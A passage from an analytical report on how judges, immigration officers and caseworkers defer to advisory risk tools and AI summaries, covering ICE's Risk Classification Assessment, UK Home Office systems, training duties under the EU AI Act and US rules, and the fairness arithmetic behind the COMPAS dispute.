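That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the wrongly marked cases were less serious and workers who never looked at the tool would also have investigated fewer of them. Comparing equally serious cases with different scores gives better evidence. Among cases that should have had the mandatory mark, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. Workers who relied on the tool would have left many of those calls uninvestigated.

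The later investigations support the staff's judgment. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers accepted more than half of the families for services when the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. But staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. The top band was the only one where they were noticeably less likely to investigate a case with an inflated score. If bail judges have the same weakness, they will be more likely to miss the errors that keep harmless people in jail.

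#### What carries over to courts

Once they had the tool, the hotline staff investigated more of the highest-risk cases and fewer of the others, so they were using the scores rather than simply distrusting the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still open the county's records, where the correct facts remained, and that they had learned the job without a score. Staff had also heard the call, which the tool had not used. A court can provide similar access to records by giving the judge the record behind the score and time to read it. But experience of working without a tool will disappear as new judges replace those who have it.

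A faulty score at the hotline also conflicted with the file, so staff could notice the error. If a defendant's record contains another man's conviction, the tool and the judge will both use the same false entry, and nothing in the file will look odd. An ordinary prediction error is even harder to catch because there is no false entry to find. The hotline study is good evidence that experienced staff can correct a malfunction, but it provides little evidence about whether they can improve on a tool that is working as designed. Most of the judges studied by Angelova and colleagues failed to do so.

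### Following the tool more, or less

In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool recommended release in about 84% of cases and judges released 83% of defendants, so making its recommendations binding would have changed which defendants went to jail far more than how many. In Dane County, binding recommendations would have raised the share of people facing cash bail from 25% to about 36%. Advising judges to follow the tool more is therefore sensible in the city but bad advice in Dane County, unless the county first changes its matrix.

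The right advice also depends on the judge. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the weaker group of judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points relative to the tool, while the better group lowered it by 1.5. On these figures, binding every judge to the tool's ranking would reduce misconduct by 2.4 points, and binding only the weaker ones would reduce it by about 2.7. That extra gain is small and would be hard for a court to obtain, because the estimates are too noisy to say with confidence which group a particular judge belongs to. A more practical idea from the study is to give the tool the facts that good judges use. That would work for facts such as mental health history, but not for very rare ones.

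A judge can also follow a tool more often for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to accept a recommendation to detain just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual practice. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detentions in those weeks brought little gain in safety.

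## Advisory tools in immigration decisions

Unlike a judge, an immigration officer usually answers to a supervisor at an agency with its own policy on how many people to detain or remove. An officer who disagrees with a tool may therefore also be disagreeing with management.

*Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security arrests as many as 500,000 migrants a year and detains more than 350,000 of them through Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Unlike poor criminal defendants facing prison, poor people facing deportation from the United States generally do not get a lawyer at public expense. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) found that almost 55% of people in ICE custody were in some fast-track process and had no hearing scheduled before an immigration judge. In the UK, people can appeal against most asylum refusals,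 but the queue had reached a record 104,400 appeals by the spring of 2026, so a wrong decision may stand for a long time before anyone reviews it.

These conditions make deference more likely, but they are not evidence of it. Researchers have documented deference to one immigration tool, the US Risk Classification Assessment, using data that show decisions changed with the tool's output. For the British tools, deference is still a prediction that critics infer from officials' workload or the design of a screen.

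### The US Risk Classification Assessment

ICE adopted the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) in 2012, when the Obama administration wanted to limit detention to people who were dangerous or likely to disappear. Its designers modelled it on bail tools. The software combined database records with answers from an interview, gave each item a weight, and rated the person's flight risk and danger to the public as low, medium or high. According to Koulish and Evans, it then made one of four recommendations:

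- detain without bond
- detain, but set a bond that the person could pay to be released
- leave the decision to a supervisor
- release

A supervisor reviewed the recommendation, along with any comments, and made the final decision.

Some ratings had little to do with prediction. Most people rated a "high" flight risk got that rating automatically because they were in expedited removal, a procedure for deporting people quickly without a court hearing. The rule applied even to asylum seekers who had family in the country and strong reasons to pursue their cases. An officer who thought "high" meant such a person was likely to flee would have misread the rating.

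The tool also had a category for people whom detention would harm most, such as those with serious illnesses or disabilities. Officers placed only 6% of people in it. These people were more likely than others to be released, but ICE still detained the vast majority of them.

#### What happened when ICE removed the release option

In 2015, ICE stopped the tool from recommending bond. On 5 June 2017 it also removed the recommendation to release, leaving only detention or referral to a supervisor. It cut referrals by two thirds as well. From then on, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

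*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions made shortly before and after that date. People arrested in the first week of June should be much like people arrested in the second, so a sudden jump in detention probably comes from the software. The share of people whom ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%.

Officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before. The invented figures below, which roughly match Hausman's proportions, show how releases can fall by half while the override rate barely changes.

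| Recommendation | Cases before | Released before | Cases after | Released after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervisor decides | 240 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Detain | 660 | 0 | 920 | 30 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **100** | **1,000** | **50** |

In this example, officials override none of the recommendations to detain before the change and 3% after it. Officials who were judging each case for themselves would have overridden about 9% after the change and kept releasing 100 people, because they were still arresting the same kinds of people.

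After the change, supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who departed from the tool's recommendation and ordered release. Their review therefore brought decisions closer to the recommendation and made things worse for people who might have been released.

Hausman's result is strong evidence of deference, because officers' decisions moved towards the tool's output when that output changed. It doesn't show that officers believed the software. They may have understood the change as an instruction from management, and Hausman suggests that their lack of independence could explain why they complied. If so, a warning about the tool's accuracy will not help an officer who already doubts the score but is afraid to contradict a supervisor. The study also cannot separate the effect of the new recommendations from the effect of changes to the flight-risk scores, and its data lacked the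 demographic details needed to compare nationalities or racial groups.

#### Officers who followed only one kind of advice

Before the tool stopped recommending release, officers overrode its release recommendations well over half the time. They almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. The bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did roughly the reverse.

ICE officers therefore deferred to the tool selectively, accepting its advice when it was to detain. Koulish and Evans see this as subversion by an agency with a punitive culture, whose officers defeated a reform that political appointees had designed to reduce detention. On their account, ICE used the tool to legitimise detention and by 2019 was detaining nearly everyone without bond, whatever their risk level.

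Officers may also have shaped the tool. *The Human Factor* (Koulish, 2019), a working paper on 1.4 million detention cases from 2012 to 2016, presents evidence that officers' preferences explain changes to the RCA. If so, officers and software agreed more often in later years partly because ICE had changed the software to match what officers already did. Hausman's finding is compatible with this. Officers had always resisted most recommendations to release, and many of the remaining releases stopped when the software no longer made those recommendations.

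### *Velesaca v. Decker*

The New York Civil Liberties Union obtained figures on ICE's New York office through a freedom of information request. Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reports that the office released about 47% of the people ICE's tool rated low risk between 2013 and June 2017, and 3% between June 2017 and September 2019. Hausman's figures are lower because they cover people at every risk level nationwide.

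The group sued in 2020 with The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, in the case now known as *Velesaca v. Decker*. Federal law requires officers to decide individually whether to release each eligible person, and the plaintiffs argued that the New York office had replaced this with a secret "no-release policy". In the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, their lawyers alleged that ICE had also altered the algorithm to rate longstanding residents as high risk. ICE denied ever having a no-release policy.

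The court issued a preliminary injunction that year. According to UCLA COVID Behind Bars' *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), ICE had to set the policy aside and return to individual decisions. The plaintiffs soon went back to court, claiming an ICE official had admitted that the agency was still using the altered tool.

A settlement followed in 2022. It requires officers to consider release in every covered case, to take disabilities and other vulnerabilities into account, and to consider what a person can afford when setting bond. Officers must also document each assessment and be trained on the settlement.

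The change on paper had little effect in practice, if the plaintiffs' next figures are right. In a March 2025 motion, they alleged that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) puts the detention rate at 99.8%, which implies about 500 cases. President Biden was in office for most of that period, so the practice was not confined to Trump's administrations.

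A federal judge has since ordered ICE to comply. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports that the agency must agree on a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers, and that court monitoring will be extended by a day for each day it fails to comply. The order binds only the New York office. Public accounts of the order do not make clear whether ICE still uses the RCA there or anywhere else. Whether it does may make little difference to the people arrested, because an office that detains almost everyone can do so without a tool's recommendation.

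### The UK's tool for choosing enforcement cases

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a system called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to select people for enforcement. It first tested the system in 2016. IPIC applies written rules to the ministry's records and does not use machine learning. The records include nationality, age, immigration history, travel documents, criminal record, markers of illness or vulnerability, barriers to removal such as a pending asylum claim, and data from electronic tags.

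Most of what outsiders know comes from redacted manuals that campaigners obtained through freedom of information requests. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) uses them to identify six sets of rules. One prepares people for removal from the UK. Three others cover people refused status under the post-Brexit scheme for EU citizens, people who have absconded, and people whose details the ministry may share with other public bodies. A fifth selects people to report to the authorities digitally. The sixth covers people who report in person, and its recommendations include detaining someone when they arrive for an appointment.

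A manager chooses an action, sets up a group of caseworkers and gives them the recommendations for that action. For some actions, the manager can filter by age or nationality. Filtering by nationality helps the ministry fill a charter flight to one country, but it also lets officials concentrate enforcement on a particular group. The caseworker sees the person's details, including any barriers to removal and signs of vulnerability, and can accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold.

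#### Is it harder to reject than to accept?

Privacy International argues that IPIC contains "design nudges" that push staff towards acceptance. The manuals support this in part.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | None required | Choose one from a menu, with an optional box for details |
| Time to change the answer under most of the rules | 5 days | 20 days |
| Time to change it in the EU citizens' cases | Until the next weekly batch | Until the next weekly batch |
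| Work in other systems | Enter the action in the casework system | Update the record so that the case does not return |

In IPIC, rejecting a recommendation takes at least one more step than accepting it. A menu choice takes a few seconds, but a caseworker with hundreds of files may notice the difference. According to the manuals, reasons for rejection help the ministry find faults in the rules or the data. That purpose is sensible, but the ministry could find faults just as well if staff also had to give reasons for accepting.

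The rest of the comparison is less clear. The Home Office says nothing happens to the person until staff enter the accepted action in another system, and the digital reporting manual confirms that staff must do this themselves. Accepting a recommendation may therefore take more work overall.

The reason for the time limits is also unclear. Staff have 20 days to change a rejection to an acceptance, but only five to change an acceptance to a rejection. Privacy International treats this difference as a nudge towards acceptance, though it may reflect the ministry's wish to act quickly on accepted cases. Either way, a caseworker who notices on the sixth day that she wrongly accepted a case can no longer correct it in IPIC.

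The instructions for reviewing recommendations are a bigger weakness than the menu. The manual on absconders tells staff to check both IPIC and the main casework databases. The manual on digital reporting tells them to accept only appropriate recommendations and check the personal details. The manual on in-person reporting explains how to accept or reject a recommendation but not how to review one.

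#### The case for IPIC and the missing evidence

The Home Office defended IPIC to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, by arguing that without it staff spend time searching for the next suitable case instead of working on one. It said that a person reviews every recommendation, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting. It also said that it checks a random sample of data from the rules each year. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) accepts that IPIC only makes recommendations and is not an automated decision-making tool.

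That ruling concerned which documents the ministry had to publish, which the regulator treated as separate from whether IPIC complies with data protection law. On 18 August 2025, Privacy International filed a complaint about IPIC's compliance, according to Computer Weekly. No outcome appears to be public. The regulator accepted that IPIC involves no profiling, but Privacy International says the ministry acknowledged profiling in its own impact assessment.

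The Home Office also maintains that IPIC only determines which case a caseworker should look at next. This is true of many recommendations, but it understates their effect. A contract for expanding the system defined an "intervention" as a set of tasks to facilitate someone's removal from the UK. A person without legal status may live undisturbed for years until an official picks up their file, so the order of the queue can determine whether they are detained at all.

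In *Automating the hostile environment*, Privacy International reasonably asks what would stop overworked officials from rubber-stamping recommendations, but it has no figures on how often they do. The Home Office could find out, because it keeps recommendations for at least five years and managers can already produce reports on what staff did with them. If the Home Office changed one of its rules on a known date, it could repeat Hausman's comparison to see whether caseworkers' decisions changed too.

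The people affected can do little to check IPIC's recommendations. None of the published policies on the relevant enforcement actions mentions IPIC, so someone detained at a reporting centre may not know that software selected them. The Home Office withholds the criteria because it believes migrants would use them to avoid enforcement. Privacy International replies that knowing what a tool recommends does not reveal how to manipulate it. Eric Loomis, by contrast, knew his scores and could check the answers behind them. Being able to check matters because Home Office records have shown the wrong name, photograph or immigration status in thousands of cases. A caseworker who checks IPIC against the same faulty record will find that they agree.

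#### The tool for reviewing GPS tags

Home Office staff must review every three months whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. From November 2022, a second tool calculated a "harm score" and recommended whether the person should keep the tag or move to a handheld tracker that scans their fingerprints several times a day. Caseworkers typed in much of the data. The tool filled in part of the form recording the outcome, so a caseworker who disagreed with the recommendation would presumably have had to rewrite that part.

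The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it saved time. However, a law firm gave Privacy International a May 2024 letter in which the Home Office referred to an automated recommendation in a client's case. The letter could have been referring to an old recommendation, or the tool could still have been in use.

### Facial age estimation

When someone arrives in the UK without documents and claims to be under 18, officials face a difficult decision about their age. A child mistaken for an adult loses legal protections and may end up in adult accommodation or detention, while the opposite mistake may place an adult among children. The Justice Gap cites Home Office figures showing that officials assessed the ages of more than 6,400 people at the border in the year to March 2025 and found 43% to be adults.

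In May 2026 the Home Office announced that immigration officers would use facial age estimation from 2027. The software is trained on millions of photographs of people of known age. It analyses features such as skin texture, lines around the eyes and bone structure, and estimates a range of likely ages. A typical result might be "most likely between 17 and 21", which doesn't establish whether the person is a child.

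The Week's *The UK's AI experiment on children seeking asylum* describes two sets of test results for age-estimation technology. In an audit by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the technology classed more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults. It was wrong 70% of the time in some tests, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing the ages and the cut-off. The other results come from a leaked report that the Home Office had tried to withhold. In that report, the technology was least accurate for people from countries such as Eritrea and Sudan, where many small-boat arrivals come from. Its estimates for girls from sub-Saharan Africa were wrong by an average of 4.6 years, enough for a 14-year-old to be judged over 18.

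A rough calculation shows how often an "adult" result could be wrong. If the Home Office's assessments are right, of 100 people who claim to be children, 43 are adults and 57 are children. If the tool classed a third of the children as adults and recognised 80% of the adults (an invented figure), it would return "adult" for 19 children and 34 adults, so more than a third of those results would be wrong. The true share depends on the children's ages, since the tool should make fewer mistakes with 12-year-olds than with 17-year-olds. The Home Office could also reduce these errors by setting a higher cut-off, but the tool would then class more adults as children. Shops that use the same technology can set a high cut-off because a customer who looks too young can show identification, while many asylum seekers have none.

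#### What "assistive" means at the border

The Home Office calls the technology an "assistive tool" that gives officers additional information and "does not replace or overrule human judgment". Officers have to make an initial decision about age with or without the tool, and they may be bad at it. The tool should therefore be judged by whether officers decide more accurately with it than without it, but the reported error rates describe the tool alone. If officers make even more mistakes than the software, the tool could protect some children.

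The software's estimate adds less to the officer's judgment than it seems to, because both are based on the person's face. The leaked report warned that estimates may be less accurate for people who look older because of a stressful journey. The software may estimate that an exhausted 15-year-old is 20, and an officer who had the same impression may take the estimate as confirmation. Sam Baron, the interim head of the British Association of Social Workers, argues that a social worker can consider a young person's background and life so far. This different evidence could expose an error that the officer and the software share.

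A researcher at Human Rights Watch told Lighthouse Reports that the promise of human judgment offers little reassurance because of automation bias. Human Rights Watch also notes that, according to the Home Office's guidance, the technology will advise human decisions "for now", and predicts that it will drift from advisory to authoritative. It compares the plan with the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, which grew over a decade from a trial into widespread surveillance.

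Both claims are predictions, since no officer has yet used the tool on real arrivals. ICE's experience gives some support to the first. The Home Office has presented the technology as a way to "crack down on fake claims", from which officers can infer that their managers worry about accepting adults as children. If they respond as ICE's officers did, they will accept estimates that someone is an adult more readily than estimates that someone is a child. The Home Office could check for this by recording each officer's own view before showing the estimate, then comparing how often adult and child estimates change that view.

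### Summaries of asylum interviews

In October 2026 the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, published a report on the Home Office's use of AI. UA.News, citing *The Guardian*, reports in *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office* that the ministry uses AI tools to summarise asylum interviews and the country information used as evidence in these cases. The group wants a public register of government AI tools and a ban on tools like ChatGPT in asylum applications. It complains that officials cite national security when they refuse to disclose information.

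The Home Office replied that trained specialists make asylum decisions, and that AI only helps them process interview records and country information. Interview transcripts can be long, applicants can wait months for an answer, and a tired caseworker who skims a transcript will also miss things. A summary that points to the relevant passages could help the caseworker find them. The Home Office says it evaluates the tools regularly and plans to publish updated results.

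#### How a summary can steer a decision

An asylum caseworker has to decide whether to believe the applicant, so small details can be decisive. In an invented interview, a woman from Iran gives the date of her arrest in the Iranian calendar, and the interpreter converts it to March 2021. Twenty questions later she notices the mistake, and the interpreter corrects it to March 2022. A machine-written summary leaves out the interpreter's mistake: "The applicant said that police arrested her in March 2021. She later said that it was March 2022."

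Both sentences are accurate, and the summary recommends nothing. But a caseworker who reads only the summary will think the woman changed her story about the central event of her claim, when the transcript shows that the interpreter made a mistake. The European Commission's draft guidelines would exempt a neutral interview summary from the AI Act's high-risk duties, and this summary might well look neutral.

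Emphasis can have a similar effect. If the summary opens with a gap in the account of her journey and mentions her injuries near the end, the caseworker may read everything else with the gap in mind. A summary may also turn "perhaps ten men, it was dark" into "ten men", so that a later estimate of six looks like a contradiction. If the summary describes her claim as political and leaves out her conversion to Christianity, the caseworker may never look up how Iran treats converts.

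Researchers usually measure deference by counting overrides, such as how often judges reject a recommendation to detain, but a summary contains no recommendation for a caseworker to override. They could instead randomly give half the caseworkers the summary and the other half the transcript, then compare the decisions. They could also remove an important fact from some summaries in a simulated case and see how many caseworkers go back to the transcript and find it.

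An error rate for summaries can also mislead if it covers only false statements. The summary of the Iranian woman's interview contains none, so it would count as error-free despite its omissions. To be useful, a published error rate would have to include omissions and separate trivial ones from those that could change the decision.

### Copilot in the immigration tribunals

UK immigration judges are officially allowed to use a restricted version of Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to prepare for hearings and write decisions. They must deliver a decision within two weeks of a hearing, and the queue of asylum appeals has nearly doubled in a year. According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, the training materials encourage judges to use AI to summarise the bundle (the evidence collected for a case), create a timeline and list the issues in dispute.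 The tool can then insert those issues into a decision template.

Lord Justice Dingemans, the senior president of tribunals, says that judges who use AI in this way arrive better prepared and with a firm grasp of the issues. The rules forbid them to use it for analysis and leave them solely responsible for the judgment. The courts service describes a more modest tool that mainly transcribes decisions judges dictate and does not help to analyse or weigh evidence. AI experts and barristers have warned that current models are unreliable and need close monitoring.

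The ban on analysis is hard to apply to a list of disputed issues. Compiling one means working out what each side claims, where they disagree and which disagreements matter. If the Iranian woman appeals and the list includes "inconsistent dates of arrest" but not "interpreter's error", the tool has done some of the analysis before the judge reads the file.

Judges may also use AI to check a draft decision against summaries of the evidence and arguments. The AI can point out matters that the draft has not fully addressed. This could catch an oversight, such as a medical report that the judge forgot to mention, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake that began in a summary. If the summary leaves out an interpreter's correction, the judge's draft may leave it out too, and comparing the two will not reveal the omission.

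An appeal hearing offers protection that a caseworker's office does not, because a lawyer who has read the whole transcript can show the judge where the interpreter corrected the date. An appellant without a lawyer may not know that the judge has worked from a summary, or that they need to point out the correction.

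## What training on a tool's limits and biases should contain

An asylum caseworker who reads a machine-written summary has little reason to search the transcript for an interpreter's correction unless someone has taught her that summaries can omit such details. Laws and policies in the EU, Canada and the United States require some agencies to train the people who use advisory tools, but let the agencies decide most of what the training covers.

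### Legal duties to train staff

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text of Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act. The article requires the developer of a high-risk system to supply it in a form that enables the people who oversee it to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system.

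Article 26(2) separately requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. A trained clerk who needs a manager's permission to reject a recommendation lacks that authority. Both articles will apply to court and immigration tools from December 2027.

Article 4 already applies, and it covers AI systems at every level of risk. It originally required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026 it has required only measures to support the development of AI literacy, and organisations need not guarantee a specific level for any individual. The European Union justified the change partly by the burden on smaller enterprises, but the weaker duty also covers interior ministries. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), organisations should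 in practice document their training but need not certify anyone's competence. A ministry might therefore argue that a general video about AI satisfies Article 4, but the video would hardly satisfy Article 26(2), which concerns the competence of the individual overseer.

Canada's directive also requires training, which the Government of Canada (2021) worded as "adequate employee training in the design, function, and implementation" of the system. A later version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* keeps employee training as a separate item. The duty appears to be still in force, since the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains how departments can comply and covers systems that only support decisions. However, an officer who has learned how a visa tool works can still be unsure what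 to do when it is wrong.

In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB M-25-21) requires federal agencies to train the operators of high-impact AI periodically. The training must be specific to the tool and to how the operators use it, so that they can interpret its output and act on it. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for decisions on bail, sentencing or parole, or produces risk assessments for immigration detention or asylum. It covers immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, but not the ordinary courts.

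The memorandum exempts small, temporary pilot projects and allows an agency's chief AI officer to waive a requirement after a written risk assessment. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, though it says that no system is too simple to count as AI. ICE could argue that its Risk Classification Assessment is exempt if staff chose the weights themselves instead of deriving them statistically.

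M-25-21 also appears to still be in force, but compliance is uneven. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the required practices or stop using the tools, and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that a handful of departments were still working on them after the deadline. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, issued a new AI directive. Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, reports that the directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its list of prohibited uses.

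A county judge who sets bail with the PSA falls under none of these rules, so any training has to come from the court, the state or the tool's supplier.

### Seven subjects to teach

Research and court cases have documented mistakes that officials make with advisory tools, and training could cover each of them. Most of the examples in the table concern the PSA.

| What to teach | Example | Mistake it prevents |
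|---|---|---|
| Permitted and forbidden uses | Wisconsin judges may use COMPAS to set supervision conditions, but not the length of a sentence | Using a supervision score as a reason for prison |
| The outcome predicted, and over what period | The PSA predicts any new arrest before trial, including one by citation | Reading a high score as a forecast of violence, or of conduct years from now |
| Validation population and date | Severson and colleagues tested the PSA on felony cases in two New Mexico districts | Trusting the score for people unlike those in the test |
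| What each band means as a frequency | In New Mexico, 34 of every 100 people with a new-arrest score of 5 had a new arrest or charge | Reading "5 out of 6" as near certainty |
| Facts the tool counts and facts it cannot see | The PSA counts a missed hearing but not the reason for it | Ignoring a stay in hospital, or adding risk for a record that the score already includes |
| How to check the inputs | A dropped charge that the data still list as pending can raise a score from 3 to 5 | Following a score that rests on a false entry |
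| How to override and record reasons | The judge enters a different order and a specific reason | Treating a recommendation as an instruction, or departing from it on a hunch |

A list of permitted uses is easier to apply if it comes with reasons. The judge who sent Montez Guise to prison in Iowa cited a recommendation for intensive supervision. A trainer could use that case to explain that a tool built to sort people already under supervision does not measure whether they should be under supervision.

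The period a score covers is easy to overlook. Suppose 40% of people with a certain score reoffend within two years, and a judge is deciding whether to release a defendant for the six weeks before his trial. If the risk were constant, only about 3% would reoffend in that time. The true figure may be higher, because people often reoffend soon after release, but it will be far below 40%. The PSA covers the time before trial, which varies, so a defendant whose case takes a year has longer to get into trouble than one with the same score whose case ends in a month.

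Training should present each frequency with a comparison. If a judge knows that the rate for all defendants in the New Mexico study was about 20%, she can see how far above average the 34% rate for a score of 5 is. Trainers could ask judges to write down what they think a 5 means before showing them the answer. If nobody has measured the local rate, trainers should say so, and the agency should consider whether it has a good reason to show judges the score.

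Judges need a list of the facts the tool leaves out and a list of the facts it already counts. Training should cover both, so that judges do not count a long record twice, as participants in Green and Chen's bail experiment did.

An official checking inputs has to look beyond the tool's data and the file, because both may contain the same false entry. The judge can ask the defendant whether a conviction is his, and a clerk can look up the original court record. Under Article 26(4) of the AI Act, an agency that controls the input data will have to ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative, but officials will still need to check each person's entries.

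#### Practising an override

Officials should practise overriding the tool as well as read about it. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes an aviation system that automatically adjusted a plane's stabiliser. Pilots with inadequate training hesitated or struggled to override it in emergencies, which contributed to fatal accidents. A judge has more time than a pilot, but she still needs to know which form to use, whether anyone must approve her decision and what happens to the reasons she gives.

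Training should also cover what counts as a good reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation. The weak predictors that misled judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, such as a missing telephone number, would make good examples, but other courts should check them against local data before teaching them as rules. A court should require reasons for both decisions, because if only rejections need reasons, the extra paperwork will encourage judges to accept.

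The same law firm's summary adds that staff may lack the independence or confidence to challenge a system, or may fear the consequences. Training can help with confidence, but it won't lead an ICE officer to recommend release if he expects his supervisor to overrule him.

#### Who has the answers

From December 2027, the AI Act will require developers to supply some of this material. Under Article 13(3), their instructions must state the tool's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The instructions must also describe the tool's performance for particular groups, but only "when appropriate". A developer might use this wording to leave out group results, although they seem relevant to any tool that helps decide who goes to jail. The agency will have to add the local frequencies and the rules on overrides, and turn a long technical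 document into something a judge can use at a hearing.

The syllabus needs some changes for machine-written summaries, which have no risk bands and make no predictions. Instead of frequencies and validation on past defendants, caseworkers need to learn how often the summaries omit something that could change a decision, and which languages, interview lengths and types of claim the agency tested. Instead of learning to override a score, they need to get into the habit of opening the transcript whenever the summary reports a contradiction, a date or a number that could count against the applicant.

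### A bias profile for two groups

A bias profile shows how a tool's accuracy and errors differ between groups of people. In the invented example below, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and the base rate of reoffending is 40% in group A and 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 | 200 |
| People flagged as high risk | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 240 | 120 |
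| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 160 | 80 |
| Not flagged, but reoffend | 160 | 80 |
| **Share of reoffenders flagged** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **Share of flagged people who reoffend** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **False positive rate** | **26.7%** | **10%** |

The tool flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and a flagged person in either group has a 60% chance of reoffending. But it wrongly flags 160 of the 600 people in group A who do not reoffend, and only 80 of the 800 in group B. A person who does not reoffend is therefore more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

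The absence of a flag also means different things in the two groups. Of the 600 people in group A without a flag, 160 reoffend, or about 27%. Of the 800 in group B, 80 do, or 10%. (These match the false positive rates only because the tool happens to flag as many people as reoffend.) A judge who is equally reassured by a missing flag in both groups will underestimate the risk in group A.

The tool is right about 1,520 of the 2,000 people, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 76% accuracy. That overall figure would hide the difference between group A, for which the tool is 68% accurate, and group B, for which it is 84% accurate.

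Leaving race out of the formula does not prevent such differences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white defendants, and most risk tools use age as a factor. They also cite research showing that a tool can overpredict women's reoffending if it ignores gender. A bias profile for a gender-neutral tool such as the PSA should therefore compare women and men who have the same score.

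To produce a profile by ethnic origin, an agency needs data on ethnic origin, which European law protects as sensitive. The new Article 4a of the AI Act allows organisations to use such data to detect and correct bias if strictly necessary and if they meet conditions on security and deletion. But it does not oblige the agencies that use the tools to look for bias.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

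If the agency wants to reduce the false positive rate in group A to 10%, to match group B, the tool can wrongly flag at most 60 of the 600 people in group A who do not reoffend.

If the tool still catches 240 of the 400 reoffenders in group A, it will flag 300 people, of whom 80% reoffend, compared with 60% of those flagged in group B. If the agency requires that figure to be 60% in both groups, the 60 false positives must make up 40% of the people flagged in group A. The tool can then flag only 150 people there and catch 90 reoffenders. Equal reoffending rates among flagged people therefore leave the tool catching 22.5% of reoffenders in group A and 60% in group B.

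The reason is arithmetic. If "precision" is the share of flagged people who reoffend, then:

*false positive rate = (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × share of reoffenders flagged*

For group A this gives 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 26.7%, and for group B 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 10%. If the last two factors are the same for both groups, the false positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal. The exceptions are a perfect tool, which has no false positives, and a tool that never identifies a reoffender. Better software can reduce the errors, but it cannot make all three measures equal while the base rates differ and some predictions are wrong.

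### The dispute over COMPAS

The newsroom ProPublica did the Broward County analysis that the court discussed in *Loomis* and published it with the article *Machine Bias* in May 2016. It treated a COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk and checked who faced a new charge within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
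| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders not flagged | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that the score meant much the same for both groups, since similar shares of Black and white defendants with higher-risk scores went on to reoffend. Both findings are true of the same data. Alexandra Chouldechova explained how in a 2017 paper, which includes the equation above.

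The equation shows that some difference was unavoidable given the base rates, but not that the difference had to be this large or that COMPAS was fair. COMPAS also flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones. If it had flagged 72% of both, and 59% of flagged white defendants had still reoffended, the white false positive rate would have been about 32%, which is closer to the 45% for Black defendants. But more white defendants who did not reoffend would have received a higher-risk score.

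The base rates are also uncertain, since recorded offending depends partly on policing. In the invented example, the recorded rate is 40% in group A and 20% in group B. If police detect offenders in group B half as often as in group A, the two groups may be offending at the same rate. The flag would then only appear to mean the same thing in both groups, because the validation study would count many of group B's offenders as not having reoffended. A bias profile should therefore state whether "reoffended" means arrested, charged or convicted.

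Northpointe and ProPublica measured different things, and the better measure depends on the decision. A judge with one flagged defendant needs to know how often people with that flag reoffend, which is what Northpointe measured. A county deciding whether to detain flagged people needs to know how many people it would jail who would not have reoffended, and which groups they come from. ProPublica's measure is more useful for that decision. The county cannot dismiss ProPublica's result as mathematically unavoidable, because it could set a higher threshold or decline to use flags for detention.

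### What a judge may do with a bias profile
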